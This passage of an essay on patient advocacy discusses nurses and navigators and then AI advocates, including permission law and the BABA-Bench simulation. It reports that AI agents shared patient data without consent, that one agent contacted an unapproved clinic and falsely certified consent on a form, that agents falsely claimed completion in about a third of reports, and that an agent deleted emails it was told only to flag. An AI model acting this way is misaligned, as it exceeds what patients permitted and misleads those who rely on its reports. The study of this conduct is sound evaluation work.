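**The client's choices.** Advocates may guide clients but may not make medical decisions for them. The Alliance of Professional Health Advocates applies the same rule to decisions about paying for care. NAHAC's code makes an exception for an advocate whom the client has appointed as a health care proxy. The two must already have a well-established relationship, the client's wishes must be in writing, and the advocate's power begins only when the client can no longer speak for herself. An advocate who is asked to do something illegal or unethical must refuse, withdraw and, if possible, help the client find someone else.

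Advocates who break the rules face limited consequences. The certification board can reprimand them or suspend or revoke their credential, but according to PACBoard's *Compliance and Enforcement*, it has no further jurisdiction, so it can't award a client compensation or stop a former certificant from working. Anyone who complains must also provide documents or other evidence, so the board is more likely to catch an undisclosed commission than a halfhearted phone call on a client's behalf.

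### Can a nurse be the patient's advocate?

Nurses once learned to be loyal to the doctor. In the 1970s, many nursing writers began to describe the nurse as the patient's advocate instead, and the American code of ethics for nurses now makes advocacy a duty. Critics have argued since the 1970s that someone employed by the hospital can't be the patient's advocate.

In 1976, a leukemia patient in an Idaho hospital asked Jolene Tuma, a nursing instructor, about alternatives to chemotherapy. Tuma discussed several, including laetrile, a worthless remedy made from apricot kernels. The patient's doctor complained, and the state's nursing board suspended Tuma's license. Idaho's supreme court reversed the suspension in 1979 because the law hadn't made clear that such a conversation counted as unprofessional conduct. To her supporters, Tuma lost her license for answering a patient's question, but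 the doctor also had reason to worry about a frightened patient hearing that laetrile was an option.

The best argument for the nurse as advocate is that she is at the bedside, even overnight. She notices when a drug isn't working and knows enough medicine to recognize a bad order, and she can often fix the problem with one phone call to a doctor who trusts her. An outside advocate would arrive later and know less, and most patients would never have one. Employment is a problem for doctors too. *Physician Patient Relationship*, a statement from the State of Oregon's medical board, requires a provider to serve as the patient's advocate without regard to "secondary interests, whether personal, financial, or institutional." If a salaried doctor can meet that standard, a salaried nurse probably can too.

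The best argument against nurses as patient advocates is that their job creates conflicts of interest, even for courageous and loyal nurses. A nurse has other patients who need her time, and she has to keep working with the doctor after a dispute. Her employer can punish her for making trouble. She also provides much of the care herself, so a patient's complaint may be about her or her colleagues, and an advocate should be free to say that the nurse made the mistake.

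Each argument is strong for a different kind of dispute. A nurse is well placed to question a dose, because the hospital also wants it to be right, but she would struggle to help a patient contest the hospital's bill or prove its negligence. Congress took a similar view in 1986, when it required agencies that advocate for people with mental illness to be independent of the services that treat them.

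The critics' objection would apply more strongly to an AI advocate that a hospital offered its patients. A nurse has her own license and can refuse an order, but the hospital could quickly change its software's instructions, and patients might never find out.

### Trials of patient navigation

Among these advocates, patient navigators have the best evidence that they work. A navigator helps people get through the steps of care, such as by booking a test and arranging a ride to it. The surgeon Harold Freeman started the first program at Harlem Hospital in 1990. The share of breast cancers found there at the earliest stage rose from 6 percent before the program to 41 percent afterward. But the hospital also offered free or cheap breast examinations, so navigation can't be the only cause of the increase.

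Later trials isolated the effect better. *Patient Navigation Services for Breast and Cervical Cancer Screening and Follow-Up*, by Nelson and Fu, combined 42 randomized trials with 39,111 participants. People with a navigator were 1.5 times as likely to have breast screening as those without one, and 1.6 times as likely to have cervical screening. These were gains of about 14 and 16 percentage points within a year. The size of the effect varied a lot between trials, but the overall direction was clear.

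Navigation can also speed up the next test after a worrying result. *Time to Follow-Up Colonoscopy After Positive Fecal Immunochemical Test* (Ganguly, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at North Carolina clinics that serve mostly poor and uninsured people. One group received stool tests by mail and a navigator's help if the result was positive, while the other received the clinics' usual care. Among those who tested positive, 69 percent of the 58 people in the first group had a colonoscopy within a year, compared with 39 percent of the 31 in the second. The first group had it 80 days sooner on average, though with so few patients the true difference could be anywhere from two weeks to nearly five months.

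Ganguly and colleagues also found that the patients who accepted the navigator's help had the shortest waits. They call this a "dose-response" effect, but people who answer the phone and accept help may be more likely to have a colonoscopy anyway. The comparison between the two whole groups is more reliable, although the mailed tests may have brought in somewhat different patients. The Hospitalist reported a smaller gain in another randomized trial, in which 55 percent of patients with a navigator had the colonoscopy, compared with 42 percent of those without one.

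For breast cancer, the evidence on follow-up is mixed. *Impact of Patient Navigation on Population-Based Breast Screening*, a review of 15 trials, found that navigation brought diagnosis forward by about 10 days but concluded that it didn't improve the resolution of abnormal results. Nelson and Fu found that it did improve follow-up, but based on only three trials.

The benefits are less certain once treatment begins. *Patient Navigation in Cancer Treatment*, a systematic review, found that navigated patients started treatment significantly sooner in 16 of 23 studies. The other seven found no significant difference or a longer wait. *Patient navigators for people with chronic disease*, another review, includes two American trials of navigation during treatment after cancer surgery. In one, with 438 patients, those with navigators finished treatment in 57 days and those without in 63, a difference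 that could be due to chance. The other trial, with 487 patients, found no significant difference in how well they kept to their treatment.

A German trial had a similar result. Porzig, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of a nurse navigation program*, randomly assigned 258 cancer patients to a year of support from a specially trained nurse or to standard care. Forty-four percent of the nurses' patients went back into the hospital, compared with 52 percent of the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant, nor were those in anxiety, depression and hospital costs. The trial fell short of its planned 338 patients and lacked hospitalization data for a quarter of those it enrolled, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Patients in certified German cancer centers also had social workers and coordinated care already, so there was less for a navigator to improve.

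Few studies have measured survival. *Improved survival of non-small cell lung cancer patients after introducing patient navigation* (Pitter, Moizs and colleagues, 2022) compared patients at a Hungarian hospital before and after it set up a navigation system. According to a later review, *Patient navigation programmes for symptomatic lung cancer patients*, the death rate was 37 percent lower with navigation. The gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted for how advanced the cancer was and how well patients were when treatment started. That could mean navigation saved lives by getting people treated earlier, but treatment itself may have improved between the two periods.

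An American study that ONS Voice reported provides even weaker evidence. Among patients with deadly cancers, 25 percent of those with navigators died within a year, compared with 30 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and the reported number of deaths is inconsistent with the reported number of patients. NAVIGATE, a Danish randomized trial of nurse navigation for vulnerable people with lung cancer, may give a better answer. WhichTrial lists its expected completion date as December 31, 2026.

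### Logistics and disagreement

In most of these trials, the navigator and the doctor wanted the same thing. The clinic had ordered the colonoscopy, and the patient needed a ride, a translator or an explanation of how to prepare. Dana's problem is different because her neurologist would rather she wait for the injections.

Studies of patient navigation provide little evidence about disputes with clinicians or insurers. *Patient navigation across the cancer care continuum* (Chan, Milch and colleagues, 2023) examined 61 systematic reviews and listed what navigators did. Twenty-two of the reviews mention scheduling appointments, and five mention advocacy. The paper gives examples of tasks in most of its categories, but none for advocacy. Some navigators may have challenged doctors, but these studies can't show whether it helped.

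They also can't show whether it did harm. Nelson and Fu looked for harms of navigation and found no study that described any, but that may be because nobody measured them. Reminding a woman about a mammogram carries little risk, but an advocate who persuades a doctor to change a prescription could cause a serious injury, so a trial of such advocacy would have to look for harm.

It would also need a different measure of success. A screening trial can count completed tests because doctors already agree that the tests are worthwhile. Counting how many patients got the treatment they asked for would reward an advocate for winning with bad arguments. In Dana's case, a better measure would be how often she was having migraines six months later, what side effects she had, and whether she still trusted her neurologist.

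Most of the available evidence about contesting decisions comes from case reports, surveys and official tallies. Kummer cites a survey in which more than 80 percent of respondents felt more empowered and successful in navigating care with an advocate. However, a coalition of advocacy organizations helped run the survey, and feeling empowered doesn't necessarily mean getting better treatment. In England, researchers from the University of Cambridge evaluated pilot IMCA services before the national service began in 2007. They relied largely on case records and interviews, which showed what the advocates did but not what the doctors would have decided without them. A 2012 review of a related English service, for people detained under mental health law, found that those who most needed an advocate were often the least likely to get one.

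According to the US government, state consumer assistance programs funded under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 recovered about $18 million for consumers in their first year. They helped roughly 200,000 people, an average of about $90 each, though many of those people probably just had a question. The total also includes money that some patients would have recovered by themselves. Financial help doesn't always work. In a 2025 randomized trial reported by HMP Global Learning Network, financial navigation for people newly diagnosed with cancer wasn't associated with less financial hardship or a better quality of life, but few of the eligible patients had enrolled.

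### What an AI advocate could take over

Navigators can do much of their work remotely. Chan and colleagues found that telephone navigation raised screening rates as much as in-person navigation. The navigator in North Carolina worked more than 150 miles from the clinics, had no clinical license, and typically made about five calls to each patient they helped. An AI has already made similar calls. Kummer describes MyEleanor, a chatbot that a New York cancer center used to contact people who had missed or canceled a colonoscopy. The completion rate nearly doubled among those who hadn't shown up. This was a quality improvement project rather than a randomized trial, and the chatbot was asking patients to do what the hospital wanted.

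Being there in person matters more when the patient can't explain the problem. An ombudsman walking through a nursing home may notice that a resident is thirsty or afraid of an aide. An IMCA can sit with someone who doesn't speak and watch how she reacts. An AI advocate would depend on the records and on what the patient or the staff told it, and the patient might need protection from the staff and the records.

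The value of local relationships is harder to assess. The North Carolina navigator didn't work for the clinics but could see their electronic records and had coordinated care for uninsured people in the state for two years. An AI with the same access might book a colonoscopy just as well. Christine's advocate had to find a specialist willing to take a paralyzed patient from another state during a pandemic. A doctor might agree to that for someone he can question and hold to her word, but no trial has tested whether doctors would agree if an AI asked.

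Human advocates are also personally accountable. A certified advocate who takes a secret commission can lose her credential, and a nurse can lose her license. These penalties are imperfect, but they fall on the person who made the choice, whereas a penalty for an AI advocate's choice would fall on its provider or user.

Cost and availability are an AI advocate's clearest advantages over a human one. Most independent advocates charge patients or their families directly, and the American certification board had certified only about 1,300 people by 2024. Some case managers in American clinics have had more than 300 patients each. An AI advocate could read Dana's whole file at midnight and call her insurer every morning, for the price of a subscription or less. But a doctor may take a human advocate's call partly because few patients have an advocate. If every patient could send a well-argued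 letter, clinics might start using their own software to read the letters.

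## Permission and the limits of what the AI may do

When Dana told her chatbot to "fight this for me," she gave it a goal but didn't say what it could do with its access to her accounts, so it has to ask or guess.

An AI advocate's delegated authority consists of the specific actions and disclosures that the patient has permitted, and no others. Four questions define it:

1. Which action may it take? Dana might let it file an appeal but not accept the insurer's offer of a third pill.
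2. Toward whom? She might let it write to her insurer but not to the school where she teaches.
3. With which information? The appeal needs her headache diary but probably not her therapist's notes.
4. Until when? Permission to contest this denial shouldn't still be in force after the dispute ends.

An agent can be loyal and still exceed its authority. If an AI advocate sent an insurer a patient's therapy notes because they showed how badly her migraines affect her, it would be acting in her interest but without her permission.

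The technology that connects agents to people's accounts does little to enforce these limits. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data, makes authorization optional. Neither it nor the other main protocols include rules on consent. A company can add a login system that gives an agent access to only part of an account, but permission to send email usually lets the agent email anyone. Agents may also fail to follow instructions. An OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta director's emails even though she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

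### What the law lets a patient sign over

American law gives patients several ways to let someone else see their records or argue their case. Three of them matter most for an AI advocate.

| | HIPAA authorization | Representative in an employer plan | Representative in Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action | A clinic, hospital or insurer may release records | Pursue a claim or appeal | Pursue a claim or appeal |
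| Toward whom | The recipients that the patient names or describes | The plan | The body handling the claim or appeal |
| Which information | Whatever the form specifically describes | Depends on the plan's procedures | Information about the claim under appeal |
| Until when | A date or event on the form, or until the patient revokes it | Depends on the plan's procedures | One year to start an appeal, then until the appeal ends or the patient revokes it |
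| Can software hold it? | No, but its provider can receive the records | Unclear | No, but an employee of its provider can |

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally stops clinics and insurers from giving a patient's records to outsiders without her authorization, with exceptions for purposes such as treatment and payment. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the patient to sign and date an authorization form that identifies the records, who may release them, who may receive them and why. The form must also warn her that the recipient might pass the records on and that HIPAA might no longer protect them.

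The recipient can be a company, so Dana could authorize her clinic to send her records to her chatbot's provider. She could also download the records and upload them herself, which requires no authorization. Either way, having her records wouldn't entitle the company to appeal for her, because that takes a different kind of permission.

If Dana teaches at a private school, her health plan probably has to follow the federal rule in eCFR's *Claims procedure*. Public schools' plans come under separate but largely similar rules. The plan can't stop an authorized representative from pursuing her claim or appeal, as the Department of Labor's *Information Letter 02-27-2019* (2019) confirms. It may check that the representative has her permission, but the check can't prevent patients from choosing their own representative, according to the same letter as quoted by BenefitsPRO (2019).

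It is unclear whether that representative could be an AI. The rule lets a plan determine whether "an individual" has the patient's authorization, and an insurer could reasonably take "an individual" to mean a human. Dana could reply that the word appears only in the clause about checking authorization, and that the right to a representative has no such limit. The rule predates AI agents, so its drafters had no reason to settle the question.

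Medicare's rule is clearer. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a written appointment signed by both the patient and the "individual agreeing to be the representative." Most people use a government form called CMS-1696, though any document with the same contents will do. An old Medicare manual from CMS, the agency that runs the program, requires patients to name a particular person, not an organization, so neither the software nor the company behind it can sign. But the manual of Medicare's hearings office, OMHA (2018), lists employees of consulting and billing firms as examples of representatives, so an employee of the AI's provider could presumably sign the form and have the AI do most of the work.

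Under the regulations, an employee who serves as a patient's Medicare representative has a small duty of loyalty: he must keep her informed about the appeal and may not act against her interest. He can't hand the appointment to another person without giving her written notice and, in most cases, getting her signature. The rule doesn't mention handing the work to software. An employee who signed for thousands of patients without reading any of their appeals might comply with its wording, but no human would actually be representing those patients.

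Once a patient appoints a representative, Medicare generally sends notices about her appeal only to the representative, and they have the same legal force as if she had received them. If an AI monitored the representative's mailbox and overlooked a notice, the patient could miss her next deadline without knowing it existed.

Dana can avoid most of these questions by having her chatbot write the appeal and sending it herself, since she doesn't need a representative to act for herself. If she tells the chatbot to submit the appeal through her insurance account, it is probably still hers, because the law treats software as its user's tool. That reasoning gets weaker as the chatbot makes more of the choices. OMHA's manual forbids representatives from signing as the patient, and a chatbot that submits forms under her login without her review comes close to doing that.

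### How well AI agents keep to their permissions

The most direct evidence comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a simulation that tested 14 AI models on 47 cases built from real patients' files with identifying details removed. In one case, a woman needs to replace a broken walker. In another, a man recovering from surgery needs meals delivered. Expert advocates reviewed each file and specified who was involved, what the AI advocate had to achieve, and what it must not do. An AI model then turned the file into a simulated case with fictional names, and a program confirmed that the case was solvable without breaking any rules.

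The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and has to find out everything else by asking. A typical case has seven parties, such as the patient, a clinic and an equipment supplier, with 31 facts spread among them. Some offices don't answer the first call, and some organizations can't help. The agent can take up to 150 actions. It can read general guides to advocacy, including one on consent.

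Each time the agent acts, the simulation checks whether the patient has given the required permission and whether the agent has confirmed the facts it is using with a suitable source. An agent that sends a patient's records to a clinic before she agrees has broken a rule, even if she agrees an hour later. To pass, the agent must achieve every required outcome, have the right permissions and evidence at each step, and do nothing the case prohibits. A fixed program grades each run, so an agent can't pass by being persuasive.

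Each model attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. The agent reached every required outcome in 921 runs, or 47 percent, but broke at least one rule in 254 of them, so 667 runs passed.

| Model | Reached every outcome | Passed every check | Share of completed runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
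| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 got better results for patients than Grok 4.6, but the two passed equally often because Grok 4.6 broke fewer rules in the cases it finished.

Missing permission was the most common problem, affecting 164 of the 254 runs. In 126, the agent acted or sent a message without the necessary evidence, and in 88 it did something the case prohibited. Some runs had more than one problem. Across all 1,974 runs, 82 percent of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent, and the most common failure was sharing a patient's information before she had agreed.

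Completed runs in which the agent broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for the others, so the agents weren't breaking rules to save time. The first permission failure typically came before the halfway point. A model that missed a permission once usually missed it again in another attempt at the same case. Reading the guide on consent was associated with only a modest improvement. Within each model, 29 percent of the runs in which the agent read it had a permission failure, compared with 39 percent of the runs in which it didn't.

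### The mobility scooter

In one case, an agent asked for consent and still went wrong. A man in Ohio wanted a mobility scooter through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Claude Opus 5 asked him for permission to contact his primary care office, and to sign and fax that office a form confirming his consent. He agreed.

The form had a box confirming that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how he could revoke it. Claude ticked it without ever raising the subject with him. About thirty steps later, it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, which he hadn't authorized it to contact. It gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number and said he had signed a consent covering the evaluation, but his consent covered only the primary care office.

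Claude therefore went beyond its authority on three of the four questions. It dealt with a clinic the man hadn't approved, gave the clinic information he hadn't agreed to share with it, and falsely certified on the form that he understood when his permission would end. It could have avoided all this by asking him two more questions. Claude's behavior was not unusual, because 16 runs reached every outcome in this case and all 16 included the false certification.

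A skeptic might call this a technicality, since the man wanted a scooter, needed the evaluation to get one, and would almost certainly have agreed to the clinic. The simulation is also stricter than real life often is. In the case of the broken walker, dealing with one charity that lends equipment requires separate permissions to contact it, to give it information, and to cancel the loan request when the new walker arrives. Few patients would want to answer that many questions. HIPAA lets a patient authorize a whole class of recipients, so the man in Ohio could have approved any clinic that needed to evaluate him for a scooter. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that their consent rules are design choices and don't replace the law.

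The skeptic's argument works better for the booking than for what Claude told people. Broader consent would have made the call to the clinic legitimate, but the man still wouldn't have reviewed the terms for revoking his permission. A primary care office that relies on such a form has no other way to know what the patient understood. If offices learn that AI agents tick the boxes whether or not patients have reviewed the terms, they will have good reason to stop accepting the forms.

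### Why the agents failed

Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a verified route, a list of steps that would solve the case without breaking a rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent, and Muse Spark 1.2's from 44.0 to 97.2 percent. They conclude that the main difficulty for these models is finding a valid route, because both can usually follow one.

This is encouraging, since it suggests that the models were able and willing to follow the rules. But the verified route includes the steps for getting consent. The published route for the walker case, for example, lists four permissions to obtain from the patient. Because the route tells the agent both how to get the walker and when to ask permission, the experiment can't show whether an agent given only the first kind of help would still ask.

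Another experiment suggests that permission needs attention separate from task completion. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced how much Muse Spark reasoned before acting, the share of runs reaching every outcome fell by 8.5 percentage points, but the pass rate fell by 27 points. With less reasoning, the model still did much of the work but broke many more rules.

No one can give a real advocate a verified route, because no one knows in advance which office will matter. A company could still have its software, rather than the model, keep a list of what the patient has approved and block any message to a recipient who isn't on it. The simulation only recorded violations and let the agent carry on. Vasudevan and colleagues plan to test whether explicit permission checks reduce the failures.

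A patient also can't rely on the agent's own account of how things went. Reviewers found 717 final reports in which an agent clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of those claims, or 32 percent, were false. Claude Opus 5's claims were right 88 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 30 percent. A patient who believed a false report might stop following up on a walker that nobody had ordered.

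These results have several limits. All three authors are affiliated with Baba, an advocacy company, and all the cases came from one advocacy platform. With only 47 cases, Claude Opus 5's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 63 percent, and the difference between the top model and the next five could be due to chance. Stronger models have since come out.

The lack of a human comparison matters more. Human advocates may also treat consent given for one office as covering a second, and nobody has graded their work by the same rules. If they break as many rules as the agents do, the results are better evidence of how hard it is to follow every procedure in American health care than of a problem specific to AI.

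The benchmark doesn't measure clinical competence either. In most of its cases, the patient already has an identified need and the advocate has to arrange the care. An agent could pass all 47 cases and still give Dana bad advice about whether to finish the trial of her second drug.

### When the deadline is tonight

Suppose Dana told her chatbot to show her every letter before sending it. It has drafted her appeal, which is due at midnight, but Dana is on a long flight and hasn't answered its messages. She has given it permission to deal with the insurer about this dispute, but she hasn't approved the letter.

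The argument for sending the appeal is that she could withdraw it tomorrow, while a missed deadline may be impossible to undo and would probably also prevent an external review. She did ask the chatbot to fight the denial, and she would probably be upset to learn that it had finished the letter but let the deadline pass.

But the same reasoning would excuse the booking at the wheelchair clinic. If an agent may act whenever it is confident that the patient would agree, her instruction to wait restrains it only when it already has doubts. The chatbot could also be wrong about Dana. Employer plans must give patients at least 180 days to appeal, so by the last night of that period she would have finished the two-month trial of her second drug, and it might be working. If it failed, her neurologist could submit a new request that satisfied the two-drug rule, and she wouldn't need the old appeal.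 A patient contesting a bill for past treatment has no such alternative, so the deadline matters much more for her.

The chatbot could instead send one sentence saying that Dana appeals the denial and will give her reasons later. This would tell the insurer almost nothing new. It is also risky, because a plan with one level of appeal must decide a request for future treatment within 30 days, and Dana might use up her only appeal before adding any evidence.

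Whether the chatbot may send even that sentence depends on what she meant by her instruction. If she wanted to check the chatbot's arguments, a notice that makes none hardly conflicts with the instruction. The chatbot could reasonably send the notice, state in it that she hasn't reviewed it, and tell her immediately. The insurer might reject the notice because she hasn't reviewed it, but claiming her approval would be false, like the tick on the scooter form. If she had said that nothing may go out without her approval, even if she misses a deadline, the chatbot should let the deadline pass.

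Other people may be able to act for a patient. In an urgent case, an employer plan must let a clinician who knows the patient's condition represent her, and the patient can request a fast appeal by phone. But Dana's migraines might not count as urgent, and her neurologist has his own doubts about the injections. A health care proxy couldn't act for her because she can still make her own decisions.

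Medicare's appeal rules are more lenient than the employer-plan rule. If someone requests a hearing without a valid appointment as the patient's representative, the patient has 20 days under OMHA's manual to fix the problem before the office dismisses the request. CMS's *Appeals of Claims Decisions* (2019) also allows late appeals for good cause. The employer-plan rule guarantees neither, although a plan or a court might still allow a second chance.

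In one BABA-Bench case, the patient is in the hospital after an acute heart problem and can't yet give meaningful consent, while the agent is supposed to arrange a scooter evaluation for her. Only 3 of 42 runs reached every outcome, and none passed. The case was difficult in other ways, so her absence may not explain all the failures, but the case is still a reason not to leave the decision to an agent's judgment on the last night.

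Dana's chatbot had the denial letter, which gave the appeal deadline, for six months. On the first day, it could have asked her what to do if it couldn't reach her as the deadline approached. She might have let it send her insurer a one-sentence appeal containing only her name, member number and the date of the denial, and only on the final day.

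## Refusing, requesting and demanding treatment

Even with a patient's full permission to ask for a treatment, an AI advocate can't make a doctor provide it. Dana can stop taking her second migraine drug tonight, and her neurologist can't make her continue. He could, however, have declined to send her request for the injections to her insurer.

A patient who refuses a treatment withholds permission for it, and the doctor must obey. A patient who requests a treatment asks the doctor to consider it, and the doctor must give a proper answer. A patient who demands a treatment claims that the doctor must provide it regardless of the doctor's opinion, and patients have no general right to that. An AI that drafts combative letters can turn a request into a demand the patient didn't intend to make.

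### Informed consent and refusal

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they treat her. Under *2.1.1 Informed Consent* (2024), part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, the doctor should check that the patient can understand the medical information and decide for herself. He should explain the diagnosis, the purpose of the treatment he recommends, and the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment. In an emergency, he may start treatment without consent if the patient can't take part in the decision and nobody entitled to decide for her is available.

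Consent is the result of a conversation between patient and clinician, and the form only records it. If an AI advocate completed a hospital's consent form for its user, the form would record a conversation that never happened.

A patient with capacity, meaning the ability to understand and make the decision at hand, may refuse any treatment a doctor recommends, according to the AMA's *1.1.3 Patient Rights* (2022). Exceptions, such as court-ordered treatment, are rare. The leading English case is the High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002). Ms B was a social work manager in her forties. In February 2001, a malformation of blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralyzed from the neck down, and she soon couldn't breathe without a ventilator. She asked the hospital to switch it off.

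Two psychiatrists decided that Ms B had capacity and then changed their minds, so the staff called off their preparations to turn off her ventilator. In August, an independent psychiatrist found that she had capacity, and the hospital accepted this. But the intensive care doctors, who had kept her alive for months, were still unwilling to turn it off. They offered to reduce the ventilator's support gradually over about three weeks. Ms B rejected the plan because it would take so long and didn't include painkillers. Her chance of learning to breathe unaided was no more than about 1 percent, and the judge thought the plan seemed designed to help the staff rather than her.

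The judge ruled that the hospital had been treating Ms B unlawfully since August. She wrote that when a competent patient refuses treatment, it is irrelevant whether the treatment would be in the patient's best interests. Doctors shouldn't take their strong disagreement with a decision as evidence that the patient lacks the capacity to make it, because the patient may have different values. If they can't carry out the patient's wishes, they must find other doctors who will. Another hospital had offered Ms B a bed and was willing to carry out her wishes. An advocate could have pressed for such a transfer months earlier.

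In principle, a patient can refuse treatment for no reason, but Ms B had to explain herself at length. *Comment on Re B* points out that the court's detailed inquiry into her reasons seems to contradict earlier rulings. An AI advocate can tell a patient that she doesn't have to give reasons, but it should also warn her that doctors may question her capacity if she refuses vital treatment without giving any.

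### Why patients can't demand treatment

Oliver Burke had a degenerative brain condition that would eventually stop him from swallowing but leave him able to think and communicate until close to his death. He feared that doctors would decide his life wasn't worth living and stop feeding him by tube, so he challenged the guidance of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. A High Court judge sided with him, reasoning that an informed patient's wishes determine what is in his best interests. In *Personal Autonomy and the Right to Treatment*, the legal scholars Mason and Laurie recall wondering whether the judge had created a right to treatment with little regard for the resources it would require.

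In *Burke v General Medical Council* (2005), the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling and endorsed a different account of how doctors and patients should decide on treatment. The doctor decides which treatments would benefit the patient overall, offers them, and explains their risks and benefits. The patient accepts one or refuses them all. If she wants something else, the doctor will presumably discuss it with her. If he concludes that it is not clinically indicated, he has no legal obligation to provide it, but he should offer to arrange a second opinion.

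Burke lost the case, but the court told him he had no reason to be afraid. Once a hospital accepts a patient, its staff have a duty to take reasonable steps to keep him alive. A doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by stopping his tube feeding against his wishes would be guilty of murder. Burke's wish to live would not create the duty to feed him, but would reinforce it. An advocate will therefore get further by identifying a duty the doctor already has than by repeating how much the patient wants a treatment.

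American professional codes take a similar position. The American Medical Association's *Medically Ineffective Interventions* doesn't require doctors to provide treatment that, in their judgment, can't reasonably be expected to achieve its purpose. The American Academy of Family Physicians' policy *Physician and Patient Relationships, Professional Responsibility* (2019) opposes compelling any doctor to prescribe against their good judgment.

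The usual defense of this asymmetry is that a refusal only requires others to leave the patient's body alone, while a demand requires someone to act, often using a bed or scanner that another patient needs. Ms B's case complicates this defense because someone had to switch off her ventilator. The law treats that as ending a treatment she no longer permitted, and the AMA sees no ethical difference between withdrawing a treatment and never starting it.

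A patient can also in effect choose a treatment by refusing all the others, but the Court of Appeal noted that this works only among treatments the doctor is prepared to give. If Dana stopped her second drug early, her neurologist still wouldn't have to support the injections, and her insurer would see that she had abandoned the drug rather than that it had failed.

Doctors also have some control over which treatments patients hear about. The 2015 *Montgomery* ruling requires British doctors to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. But *Reasonable Alternative Treatments* (2023), a legal review, concludes that a patient still has no right to an alternative that her doctor reasonably considers inappropriate to discuss. She can't ask about a treatment she has never heard of, so an AI adviser can help just by mentioning it.

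### Two advocates for one patient

Dana's neurologist could fairly call himself her advocate too. The AMA's *Opinion 1.1.1 Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026) requires doctors to put their patients' welfare above their own interests and their obligations to others, and to advocate for that welfare. The neurologist and the chatbot can therefore disagree without either being disloyal to her. He is trying to protect her health as he judges it, while the chatbot is arguing for what she has decided she wants. If the chatbot treated him like her insurer, it would misunderstand his motives, and she might lose his support, which her appeal needs.

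The neurologist also has duties that can conflict with Dana's wishes. An advocate can't remove these duties, but it can ask how they apply in Dana's case.

| Duty | What it means | What an advocate can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Not giving a treatment likely to do more harm than good | What harm do you expect, and how likely is it for this patient? |
| Fairness | Not letting one patient's care seriously compromise the care of others | Who else could treat her, and how soon? |
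| Conscience | Not having to act against deeply held moral beliefs | Will you refer her to someone who doesn't share your objection? |
| Stewardship | Not using up shared resources without good reason | Did cost or scarcity affect your advice? |

The duty of fairness also has limits. The AMA's *1.1.2 Prospective Patients* (2022) lets a doctor turn away a new patient if treating her would seriously compromise other patients' care, but the doctor's obligation to accept her grows with her medical need.

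The AMA's *Physician Exercise of Conscience* limits doctors' freedom to act on their conscience. They must honor an informed refusal of life-sustaining treatment and tell patients about all relevant options, including ones they object to. They should generally refer the patient elsewhere for a treatment they won't provide. A doctor whose beliefs rule out even a referral should still give the patient impartial guidance on finding out how to get the treatment.

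Stewardship is more controversial. When two treatments offer a patient similar benefits and risks, the AMA's *11.1.2 Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022) tells doctors to choose the one that uses fewer resources. *Doctors advised to consider costs in care choices* (O'Reilly, 2012) reports that the AMA adopted this policy over objections that it could limit doctors' ability to advocate for individual patients. The AMA considers the policy compatible with putting the patient first. That is convincing when the treatments work equally well, but it doesn't settle what to do when the more expensive one is slightly better. The policy also requires doctors to disclose when limited resources influence a decision, so Dana's chatbot can ask her neurologist whether the price of the injections affected his advice.

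### Three disputes

A doctor might recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to a man who doesn't want to take it. His AI advocate can ask for the doctor's reasons, an estimate of the man's risk of a heart attack with and without the drug, and any alternatives. It can also ask for his records and a second opinion. He doesn't need any of this to refuse. If he still says no, the advocate can insist that the doctor respect his decision and keep treating his other conditions.

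The advocate can't require the doctor to stop recommending the statin or to record that the man doesn't need one. Patients should be able to expect their doctor's honest view of what is best for them. The advocate also has to be careful not to exaggerate the drug's side effects, because the man's refusal would bind the doctor even if it were based on false information. Before delivering a refusal, the advocate should make sure the man has heard the doctor's case for the drug.

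In the second dispute, a woman with back pain asks for an MRI scan. Her doctor follows a guideline that advises against scanning people who have no signs of a more serious problem. Doctors may decline to provide care that has no medical indication, according to the AMA (2022), so the woman can't insist on a scan. But her advocate can ask which guideline the doctor is using and whether it fits her case. The advocate can also ask what else might relieve the pain, and which new symptoms or how many more weeks of pain would change the doctor's decision.

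An AI that has read the guideline can also identify which symptoms would get her the scan. It can ask whether she has had any numbness or weakness, since she may not have realized that these symptoms matter, but it must not suggest that she report numbness she doesn't have. A false symptom could get her an urgent scan ahead of someone who needs it more, and would mislead any doctor who later relied on her record.

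The woman is also entitled to seek a second opinion, and a second doctor might notice something the first one missed. But her AI advocate can contact 30 clinics as easily as one. If several doctors have examined her and given the same answer for the same reasons, more appointments are unlikely to tell her anything new, and they take time from other patients. Her advocate should tell her this, even if it could probably find a doctor who would say yes.

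The third dispute is the hardest. A woman with advanced cancer, who can still make her own decisions, wants intensive care if her lungs fail. Her doctors call it futile. They may mean that a ventilator couldn't keep her alive, which is a medical prediction, or that it could do so for only a few days, in a condition they think isn't worth prolonging. The second judgment depends on what she values, and she might want those few days if, for example, her daughter is getting married on Saturday.

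The AMA holds that no single definition of futility can cover every case, because the meaning depends on the patient's values and goals. *Burke* supports a competent patient who wants to stay alive, but the case concerned tube feeding, which takes far fewer resources than intensive care.

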